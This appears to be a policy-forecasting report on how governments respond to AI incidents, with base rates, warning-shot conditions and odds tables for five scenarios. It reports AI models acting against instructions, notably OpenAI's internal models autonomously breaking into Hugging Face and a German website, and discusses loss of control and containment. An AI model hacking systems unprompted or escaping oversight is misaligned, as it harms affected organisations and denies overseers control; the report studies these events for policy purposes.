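The most useful error in the base rates concerns the timing of binding measures. The older cases suggested that officials who have the power to act use it within weeks. After ChatGPT's release, Chinese regulators and the US president both used existing powers, but took between seven and eleven months. They had no quick action available, such as closing a plant or freezing an exchange's assets, because they first had to decide what to require of chatbot makers. Officials seem to use their legal powers quickly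 when there is something obvious to forbid.

The two disputed cases of overreach are Biden's order, which a new president revoked, and the June license requirement, which cut off users the government did not want to block. Courts took more than a year to strike down the 1996 indecency bans, and the responses to Grok, the test incidents and Waymo are less than a year old.

Governments have not responded faster to AI shocks overall than to older ones. Only two of the nine dated first acts after AI shocks came within a week, compared with seven of 13 after older shocks. In the United States, companies have made voluntary promises more often after AI shocks (two of three) than after older ones (two of eight, Dolly and Three Mile Island). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time.

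The cases differ more clearly in how soon a binding government order accompanied the promises. After Dolly and Three Mile Island, the government issued one within 40 days. The order that followed ChatGPT came 101 days after the companies' commitments, and none has followed the test incidents.

The chance of a statute within a year is the rate most worth updating. Only the seven ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases have had a full year, and they include one such law, on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek. If the true rate were 29%, seven cases would produce one law or none about a third of the time. Europe's negotiators reached even a political agreement eight days too late to meet the one-year limit. Adding the seven cases to the older 15 gives five statutes in 22 cases, which puts the estimate at 25%, with a 90% range of 12% to 40%. Not counting the two narrow laws, on DeepSeek and on the Three Mile Island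 inquiry, lowers the estimate to 17%. The test incidents will enter this count when Congress passes a law or when a full year has passed, on 21 July 2027, whichever comes first.

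## Whether AI will follow the pattern

The base rates are a good guide to the next AI incident only if governments treat it much as they treated older shocks. Some writers expect a weaker response to AI than to other technologies, and others expect a stronger one. Adjusting a forecast for their arguments risks double counting, because the 25% chance of a statute within a year already reflects seven AI cases, and rivalry with China and lobbying by AI companies affected those cases too. An argument should change the estimate only if it identifies something that the next incident will have and those cases lacked.

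### What an effective warning shot needs

For a warning shot to persuade governments to restrain AI, the event would have to meet eight conditions:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. Timely: it comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough to create a shared moment.
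5. Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds have to change.
6. Attributed: people believe that AI caused it.
7. Backlash: it makes people want less AI development, not more.
8. Response available: influential people already have a workable proposal.

The last condition depends more on politics than on the event. The table grades four possible events on the other seven conditions, and the grades are rough judgments.

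| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI in military command | Armed robots policing crowds | AI attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | unclear | yes | probably | yes |
| Timely | unclear | yes | probably | probably |
| Visceral | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sudden | yes | no | unclear | unclear |
| Unexpected | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Attributed | no | yes | unclear | probably |
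| Backlash | no | no | unclear | unclear |

A pandemic would frighten everyone, but the virus may carry no sign that AI helped design it. AI would also help develop the vaccine, which could make people want more AI. Military uses of AI are mostly secret and have spread gradually. In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a source told CNN the episode "almost started a war", but the public heard of it only in September. An attack on infrastructure ranks highest in the table, although cyberattacks are familiar and the obvious response is better defensive AI.

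These are conditions for restraint, and governments can act without meeting them. Sputnik fails the backlash condition because it made Americans want more rockets, yet the response was enormous. Congress also legislated repeatedly on Covid-19, although scientists still dispute its origin. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities together would also be a mistake. Seven conditions with a 70% chance each would give an 8% chance of meeting them all, but they tend to occur together, and governments have often acted when several were missing. The list is therefore more useful for predicting the form of a response than its speed.

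The pattern may also leave out how AI companies influence which incidents alarm officials. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) examines why the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed officials when earlier AI attacks had not. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and few people noticed. The essay suggests that the July incidents drew attention partly because the AI companies stressed their importance.

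That explanation is plausible, but there are others. People directed the Chinese and Mexican attacks, while nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Officials in Washington also had more reason to care about an American company than about Mexico's tax records. Forecasters can still expect letters and inquiries to come sooner when the developer prominently announces an incident.

Gwern, a writer on AI, calls the idea of a warning shot "viciously circular", because people say they will believe in a risk after an event that convinces them of it. Some people will see an event as a near miss, while others will see the same event as proof that nothing bad happens. The idea of a policy window has the same weakness, and the remedy for both is to make a specific forecast in advance.

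### Incidents that are hard to pin on AI

Governments can respond to an AI crisis only if they know that AI was involved. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) describes a longer delay. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's models had hacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks. Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) points out that companies cannot disclose behavior they never detect.

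A model that runs on a company's servers can leave better evidence than a virus, because the company may keep records of what users asked and what the model did. The developer has no such records when someone downloads a model and runs it privately. A careful criminal would use a downloaded model or divide the work among several accounts.

Governments usually respond to harm even when its cause is unknown, but their response addresses only the visible harm. After an unexplained pandemic they would pass health measures, and after an unexplained blackout, rules for power companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investigators publicly tie a pandemic to AI within a year, and a 25% chance that a law on AI soon follows if they do. The chance of an AI law that year is then about 5%, even if the pandemic leads to a dozen other laws.

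Forecasters should check whether the developer or an independent investigator names the model within the first month. Once OpenAI had named the model, officials knew which company to pursue. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records on 3 August, a day before the White House meeting, and that Alabama sent a subpoena on 20 August. If nobody names a model, forecasters should expect AI rules to come more slowly, and should count the time only from the day somebody does.

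### Getting used to it

Some harms may arrive so gradually that no single day seems alarming. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. Reports of AI agents breaking into computers may stop being newsworthy once there have been a hundred of them.

The evidence so far points the other way. Official acts multiplied in the ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. California's attorney general opened an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on September 30 about "incidents", in the plural. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself but followed other wake-up moments for American regulators. This fits the finding that repeated floods open policy windows more often than single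 ones, though ten weeks is too short to rule out boredom.

Officials can also respond to slow harm without any shock. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December a coalition of state and local prosecutors sent non-binding letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The prosecutors asked for stronger safeguards after cases linking AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas.

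If habituation is real, the fifth incident of the same kind should get a weaker official response than the first. If forecasters see this happen, they should expect fewer new laws and more lawsuits under existing ones. The base rates for shocks would not need to change, because they exclude slow harms, but fewer AI incidents would count as shocks.

### A crisis that leads to more AI

Some people first concluded from the Hugging Face attack that defenders needed fewer restrictions. Leading American models had refused to help the company's staff analyze the attack because the work looked too much like hacking, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Kahn and Forlini that unrestricted open models were necessary for such emergencies. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that US policy should support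 open models that can compete with Chinese ones.

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, which would require them to do more of the defending themselves. A government can react both ways, for example by limiting who may use a powerful hacking model while buying it for its own agencies. The first month's budget requests should show which reaction is stronger. Requests for AI tools would be a reason to predict money and contracts, as after Sputnik, but would not make binding limits much less likely. They would also raise the risk of overreach, because governments can easily justify spending by pointing to a threat that nobody has measured.

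### Rivalry with China

Officials who believe the United States is in a race with China have a reason to oppose any limit on American companies. Cold War rivalry did not prevent the two conventions after Chernobyl, though those texts left out the difficult subjects. Rivalry with China also did not stop the Commerce Department from cutting off Anthropic's models in June 2026. China's rules for chatbots, which came before any American ones, make it harder to argue that every rule puts China ahead.

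Nuclear history suggests that rivals are more likely to agree on controls when both are at risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* recounts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One researcher in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from other countries. An AI incident that harmed both the United States and China would therefore be a better opening for agreement than one that harmed only the country behind in the race.

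Forecasters can watch whether officials name China when they oppose a specific bill, and whether Beijing restricts its own developers after an incident. US-China rivalry is a reason to expect voluntary commitments and narrow security orders. But it was already affecting American policy after ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so a forecaster who uses the updated rates should lower them only a little, if at all.

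### The case against waiting for a disaster

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that hoping for a warning shot is callous and encourages people to neglect the work of persuading the public. They also doubt that an AI disaster would be easy to recognize. In one imagined case, an AI system that manages hospital equipment kills thousands of patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have already settled on an explanation.

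Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting frontier AI development, answer "Maybe" to the question *Will there be warning shots?* on the book's website. They expect any AI capable of killing everyone to avoid clumsy mistakes, so a visible disaster would come from a weaker system. Companies could then claim that it failed because it was not intelligent enough. As an example of a wasted warning, they cite Covid-19, after which the world did not ban gain-of-function research.

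Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents the way engineers do. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it without knowing what went wrong inside, which makes it more likely that a rule will address the wrong cause. This ignorance matters less when the fault lies outside the model, and several security researchers told Kahn and Forlini that stronger containment would help regardless of what the model was trying to do.

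The two authors grant that a small AI disaster might lead to a very harsh response, citing the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Irwin reports one proposal for a similarly drastic AI policy, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. The chance of a sweeping ban is small, but it should rise if supporters of such a ban take senior posts in an administration, and so should the chance of overreach.

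### When the danger reaches the leaders themselves

An AI system that escaped human control might threaten the politicians responding to it, which most past disasters did not. Some campaigners therefore think the usual comparisons are the wrong reference class, and that leaders who understood the danger would treat AI like a hostile power before it killed anyone. The atomic bomb lends this view some support, because governments understood what it could do before anyone had tested one.

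Governments first reacted to the prospect of nuclear weapons by building them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. Fear for their survival led governments to act on a vast scale, but not cautiously.

Leaders would also have to believe in the danger. Connor Leahy, a campaigner against superintelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA had both voiced grave concern about the latest models. That concern was about hacking, a more familiar danger than AI acting on its own. The evidence would be stronger if a head of government publicly described loss of control as a threat to the state, or if national security staff took over the subject from science and commerce officials. Either change should shorten the expected time to a binding order, possibly to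 days, and raise the expected rate of overreach, because secret evidence is hard for a legislature or a court to check.

### A few large companies

A handful of companies build the most capable American models, and a government can impose requirements on them quickly, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. Some researchers in the nuclear review compare chips to uranium because both are physical ingredients that governments could control, although chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

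Concentration also gives the companies power. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) writes that they largely define the risks and the terms on which others examine those risks. A Lawfare article on the Hugging Face break-in argues that OpenAI turned a crisis into publicity for its models' abilities, but stresses that the company did not stage it. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, accused leading companies of seeking complicated rules that smaller rivals could not meet. A company can therefore resist a law or help write one that suits it.

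In July the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Under the accord that followed in September, the companies hire their own auditors. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that companies use only internally, which is where the July incidents began.

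When a few companies dominate AI, an executive order can take effect sooner because officials have fewer companies to reach, but those companies are also well placed to weaken or delay a statute. Two facts would help show which effect matters more after an incident: whether an equally capable model is free to download, since an order to a single company would then achieve little, and whether the companies drafted the standard that officials adopt.

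### What analogies can still do

Some critics reject these comparisons entirely because AI differs so much from earlier technologies. The nuclear review, which covers 43 works, collects the main objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, it is hard to detect because it is software, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and countries do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

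The review replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail for AI, and remind people that governments once seriously discussed ideas that now sound extreme. Base rates depend even less on similarity, because they describe how legislatures, courts and agencies behave. Congress, for example, has the same rules for passing a bill on AI as it had for one on cloning.

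The speed of AI development is the difference from past technologies most likely to make a forecast wrong. If a rule takes two years to write and defines dangerous models by a threshold that ordinary models have already passed, it may burden the wrong companies. Comparing a draft's threshold with current models would reveal the problem before the rule took effect. Accounting for AI's speed would mainly raise the expected rate of overreach.

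### Plans made before the crisis

People who want a particular government response to an AI crisis can improve its chances now. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that studied WannaCry and Covid-19, argues that crises rarely create new ways to govern and mostly speed up existing ones. Countries without plans are likely to have other countries' rules imposed on them.

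The paper's example of a prepared agreement is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting years before other governments were ready to agree. Chatham House recommends that governments settle the scope and main duties of an AI agreement in advance, divide it into parts that can fit different crises, and use enforcement bodies that already exist. It also proposes emergency powers, such as demanding a company's data or temporarily restricting a system, that would take effect when an incident meets a published definition. Courts and transparency rules would limit misuse of these powers.

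*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is planning what to do after an AI warning shot, especially an ambiguous one. Past technological shocks support planning, because governments more often passed statutes quickly when a proposal already existed. But possible overreach was also more common in those cases. A proposal written for one danger may be enacted after a different one, and negotiators who work before a crisis must guess what it will be.

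A forecaster can check whether a draft agreement or an emergency power exists and which incidents would trigger it. A power that clearly covers an incident should shorten the expected wait for a government response to days or weeks. A draft law should shorten the wait less, but it is a better guide to the form of the response. The main frontier AI proposals in Congress already share several features, so it is easier to predict what an American statute would contain than when it would pass.

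## Forecasts for five plausible AI incidents

Each forecast starts from how often the US government acted after past shocks and adjusts that rate for the incident. The adjustments are judgments, so it matters how much the forecasts would change if the adjustments were wrong.

### Adjusting a rate with odds

Take the six cases behind the survival curve (five American shocks and Terra in South Korea). Two of them led to a statute within a year, and the rule of succession turned that into a rate of 37.5%. To adjust a rate, first convert it to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

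odds = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6

Then multiply the odds once for each feature of the new case that should raise or lower them. Suppose that legislators already have bills ready, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, and that the legislature is divided, which multiplies them by 0.5. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability:

0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

0.45 / 1.45 = 31%

Multiplying a probability directly can give an impossible answer. Multiplying a 70% chance by 1.5 gives 105%, whereas multiplying its odds by 1.5 gives a probability of 78%.

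In principle, a multiplier can be calculated from data as the number of times more common a feature is among cases with the outcome than among cases without it. In the table of 15 older responses, three of the four that led to a statute within a year had a ready-made proposal, compared with two of the other 11, so the multiplier would be about 4. But 15 cases are too few to rely on, and the 1.5 is a more cautious guess.

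Even less evidence supports the 0.5 multiplier. The space act and the online indecency law both passed while the president's opponents controlled Congress, and the cloning ban failed because legislators disagreed about what it should prohibit. It therefore makes sense to lower the odds when legislators disagree about the content of a law, but not merely because two parties share power. Multiplying for both features may also count some of the same evidence twice, since a disputed subject usually attracts many bills.

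The answer depends heavily on these guesses:

| Multiplier for ready bills | Multiplier for a divided legislature | Chance of a statute within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 64% |

Even if both multipliers were exactly right, the starting rate could be anywhere from 13% to 66%, which would put the forecast between 10% and 59%. A forecast that reflects this uncertainty would be "about 30%, but possibly as low as 10% or as high as 60%".

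### Starting rates and resolution criteria

A better reference class for the five incidents is the ten American responses in the older and AI tables that have run long enough to count. Four had a first official act within a week, and four had a binding measure within 180 days. By the rule of succession, each rate is 42%, with a 90% range of 20% to 65%. Four also had a statute within a year, but two of those were the narrow laws on the Three Mile Island inquiry and the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek. Excluding them, the rate is 25%, with a range of 8% to 47%. The strict count of overreach across all governments gives a rate of 18%, with a range of 5% to 34%.

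A forecast that nobody can check is worth little, so these rules decide what counts:

- **Incident.** The public learns of sudden harm, and within 90 days a US agency or the AI's developer confirms that AI played a part. The clock starts when the public learns of the harm. For a rival's lead, it starts when the public learns of the rival's system.
- **First official act, within 7 days.** A federal body issues an order, opens an inquiry, schedules a hearing or creates a team. Remarks to reporters do not count.
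- **Binding measure, within 180 days.** A federal rule, order, ban or law requires something of people other than the suspects. A private letter to a company counts from the day it becomes public.
- **Statute, within 365 days.** The president signs a law, or Congress overrides a veto, creating a new duty, ban, power or agency aimed at the danger that the incident exposed. Laws that only help an inquiry, fund existing programs or remove a product from government computers do not count.
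- **Clear overreach, within five years.** A court strikes down a substantial part of the response, a later government repeals it or leaves it unused, or an official review finds that it cost far more than the harm it prevented or had the wrong target.

Each cell below gives the multiplier on the starting odds, the resulting chance and, in brackets, the range from applying the same multiplier to both ends of the starting range. Percentages are rounded to the nearest five points.

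| Incident in the United States | First official act, 7 days | Binding measure, 180 days | Statute, one year | Clear overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 42% | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Cyberattack using AI cuts an essential service | ×8: 85% (65–95) | ×2.5: 65% (40–80) | ×1.5: 35% (10–55) | ×0.75: 15% (5–30) |
| Frontier model acts against instructions and causes public damage | ×3: 70% (45–85) | ×1.5: 50% (25–75) | ×1: 25% (10–45) | ×1.5: 25% (5–45) |
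| Rival state takes a sudden lead | ×1.5: 50% (25–75) | ×3: 70% (45–85) | ×2: 40% (15–65) | ×2.5: 35% (10–55) |
| Biological attack or outbreak in which AI played a part | ×8: 85% (65–95) | ×5: 80% (55–90) | ×2: 40% (15–65) | ×2: 30% (10–50) |
| Widespread harm to consumers or children | ×0.7: 35% (15–55) | ×0.5: 25% (10–50) | ×1.5: 35% (10–55) | ×2: 30% (10–50) |

Errors in the multipliers change forecasts most when the forecasts are near 50%. Halving or doubling the multiplier behind a 35% forecast moves it to about 20% or 50%. The same change to an 85% forecast moves it only to about 74% or 92%.

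### A cyberattack that cuts an essential service

The closest case is the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, which led to fuel shortages in the southeastern United States. The government eased its limits on truck drivers' hours the day after the company announced the attack, so that trucks could carry more fuel. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline owners to report attacks. A law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to do the same followed after 311 days, though Russia had invaded Ukraine less than three weeks before the signing, which probably helped it pass.

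Other attacks led to weaker government responses. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, and many pharmacies could not bill insurers. The health department took three weeks to open a formal investigation and imposed no new security rule within 180 days. WannaCry never led to such a rule either.

The federal response depends heavily on which service fails. The Transportation Security Administration can issue orders to pipelines, railroads and airlines at short notice. Federal power over water systems is weaker. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the computer security of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states sued. Cyberattacks have already disrupted water utilities, as in Minnesota in July 2026.

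Congress will also have to return to the subject soon, because a law that protects companies when they share information about cyberthreats expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Legislators could attach new requirements to its renewal, which is one reason to raise the odds of a statute. Most such requirements would apply to the operators of pipes and power lines. The chance that Congress regulates AI itself within a year of such an attack is perhaps 10%.

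### A frontier model that acts against instructions

In this scenario, an AI agent disables a city's payment system while working on an unrelated task. The closest cases are the Morris worm and the test incidents of summer 2026, which led to official reviews and voluntary promises but no binding rules soon afterward. Because the harm to the public would be visible, officials would probably act faster than they did in those cases, as they did after Three Mile Island.

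The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that an administration can restrict a model within days, but it doesn't show that the administration has a suitable legal power for this incident. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a license for particular exports. Before June, the department had regularly used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never to restrict exports to all foreigners. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter rested on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. A model that damages an American city while working for an American customer fits neither well.

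Lawyers disagree about the alternatives. In a 2024 memo, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the Institute for Law & AI considered the Defense Production Act, the export rules, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law particularly promising. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the Defense Production Act, the emergency economic powers or the Communications Act would let a president force companies to submit models for testing. Five weeks after their article was published on 5 May, Commerce turned to the export rules.

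The Defense Production Act may remain an option. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that Trump turned to the act in October to increase fuel production. Legal doubts are weak evidence that officials will hold back, and stronger evidence that a court may later stop them.

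This is why overreach is more likely here. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually close to the Democrats, argues that the June controls effectively turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

Congress has a proposal ready. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so most of the drafting must have come earlier. It names Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as the member introducing it, although the office of Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus that companies should publish and follow safety frameworks, which makes the likely content of a law easier to predict. The dispute over whether federal law should override state law lowers the chance of a statute by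 about as much as the draft and the consensus raise it, so the forecast stays at 25%.

### A rival's sudden lead

Sputnik and DeepSeek are the only two cases of a rival country's breakthrough, and government spending differed after them. Governments adopted a binding measure within 40 days of each, an order to build a rocket after Sputnik and a set of bans on an app after DeepSeek. After another Chinese breakthrough, the most likely measures are again bans on using the product on government devices, together with tighter controls on chips, because officials can impose both without Congress.

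A statute is more likely here than after most shocks because Congress passes a defense authorization law almost every year, and legislators can add a clause about China to it without finding a separate majority. That law has already included the order to remove DeepSeek's software. The order would not count as a statute under the criteria above, but a new agency or a ban on private use would.

This incident has the highest chance of overreach in the table. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missile strength for four years. A lead in AI may be just as hard to measure, since benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model a rival can run or what its military can do with them. If nobody outside the companies and agencies that would receive the money has tested the rival's system, the chance of overreach should be nearer the top of the range.

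### An outbreak in which AI played a part

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best comparison. They killed five people and came just after the attacks of 11 September. Within 22 days of the first reported case, the Patriot Act restricted who could possess dangerous biological agents. A second law, 251 days after that case, required laboratories that held such agents to register. Without the September attacks, Congress might well have moved more slowly.

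Officials declared a public health emergency and restricted travel from China 31 days after China first reported the Covid-19 outbreak. The funding pause came about four months after the 2014 laboratory scare. Governments adopted a binding measure within 180 days of each of the three shocks, which supports a high figure, but a forecaster picked these cases knowing how they ended.

The 40% chance of a statute includes laws about laboratories, disease monitoring and the sale of synthetic DNA. A law that regulates AI models has perhaps a 20% chance, even given that someone confirms AI's part in the outbreak within 90 days, as the criteria require. Without that confirmation, the chance would fall to a few percent.

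Governments could overreach by blaming the wrong source. Investigators of the anthrax letters first focused on a scientist whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars, and they took years to name another suspect. If officials announce within days which model helped an attacker, they may be relying on evidence that nobody outside the government can examine.

### Harm to consumers or children

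This is the hardest of the five incidents to assign a date to, because harm to consumers often accumulates before anyone reports it. The forecast covers only sudden revelations, such as leaked documents showing that a chatbot had encouraged thousands of children to hurt themselves.

Federal officials have responded to such news within weeks but seldom within a week. After parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took 16 days to demand information from seven companies that offer chatbots. The Senate passed a bill 12 days after the Grok scandal began, and a committee held a hearing 28 days after the cyberporn story. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, but a case usually takes many months, so a binding federal measure within 180 days is unlikely. States can act faster. California enacted a law on companion chatbots 48 days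 after the suit against OpenAI, though legislators had introduced the bill that January.

Congress has more proposals ready on this subject than on any other in the table. Tech Policy Press reported that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children in December 2025, some of them about chatbots. Many of the narrower bills had support from both parties, but legislators disagreed over whether the broad ones should override state law. That month, a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2025) listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. The bill that the Senate passed after the Grok incident had not become law by June 2026 (Steptoe (2026)), and it will lapse with the other pending bills when the new Congress meets in January.

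IAPP's *AI risks are here* reports a panelist's view that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and the press also matter. That fits this subject, where a single well-documented case can alarm legislators more than statistics do. It also fits the 1995 scare over online pornography. The free speech problems that defeated the indecency law could also defeat a law about what chatbots may say to teenagers, but the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on age checks makes a narrow law more likely to survive in court.

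### The EU, China and Britain

Other governments would use different powers to respond to the same five incidents, and the differences are largest when a frontier model acts against instructions. The table gives rough estimates for that incident, without ranges because each government has so few past cases. The EU figures include actions by national authorities as well as the European Commission.

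| Government | First official act, 7 days | Binding measure, 180 days | Statute, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| European Union | 80% | 60% | 5% |
| China | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Britain | 65% | 20% | 15% |

The European Union is the only one of the four with a law written for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the Commission ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine companies that refuse. Nobody yet knows how fast it will use this power, since it may first hold a formal dialogue with the company. National privacy regulators can act within days if personal data is involved, as Italy's has done twice. The EU is very unlikely to pass a new law within a year because its usual procedure takes longer.

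Europe should also learn of incidents sooner. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, which are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show some other way that they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's law requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's law will require a report within 72 hours. Early reports help officials but complicate the forecasts, which count only from the day the public learns of an incident.

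China has the most explicit emergency planning for AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, containment and rescue, and rebuilding. Guidelines for generative AI, updated in September 2025, apply the same phases, sort incidents into ten categories and rank them by four levels of severity.

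The guidelines are not binding, and most of China's AI rules concern content and ordinary security more than catastrophes. But regulators can already refuse to let a public service launch, and in early 2026 they moved quickly to restrict the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. The largest uncertainty is whether the outside world would hear about an order, since the Soviet Union hid the Kyshtym explosion for decades. A secret order would count as no action under the criteria above.

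The British government has strong powers over some consequences of AI but few over the models themselves. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of energy, transport or health services. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use the act even for Covid-19, so the table gives a binding measure only a 20% chance. If a cyberattack cut off electricity, sector regulators could act and ministers could make emergency regulations, so the chance would be closer to the American figure.

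For harm to children, Britain and the EU should respond faster than the United States, because both already regulate online platforms. Ofcom opened its Grok investigation on day 11 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A binding measure within 180 days might have an even chance in either place, twice the chance in the United States. The order reverses if the incident is a rival taking the lead in AI, because the United States and China can find money at short notice most easily, whereas the EU agrees its main budget for seven years at a time.

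### Forecasts that others have published

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, about AI harms between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median member of each group gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a new AI system's public launch for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028.

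A 50% chance by the end of 2030 is about 14% a year when spread evenly. In August 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)), or about 12% a year. The starting rate for a statute in the year after a shock is roughly twice these rates. Romano also counted about twice as many banking laws in and just after crises as in calm years, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the questions cover different measures and governments.

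The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 16% to 18% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the event to involve errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Smaller incidents, which are much more likely, would also meet the criteria above.

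Question wording explains many of the differences between forecasts. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 21% chance to *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers the calendar year 2026. The matching question on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 26% in May. The Manifold page quotes the criteria, under which the statute or order must impose a new safety requirement on a private company. The Commerce Department's June letter was binding but was neither a statute nor an executive order, and the September accord is voluntary.

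In May, betting odds implied a 38% chance that by July Trump would order federal review of AI models before their release, and a 55% chance that he would do so by the end of the year (Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?*). On 2 June he signed an order that invites such reviews but does not compel companies to share information (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Two people who had made the same prediction in May could therefore have disagreed in June about whether it had come true.

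Market prices can also tell us very little. CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed one market at 35%, but buyers were offering 20 cents per contract while sellers were asking 50, and only $14 had been traded that day. That 35% is weaker evidence than the judgment of 820 forecasters.

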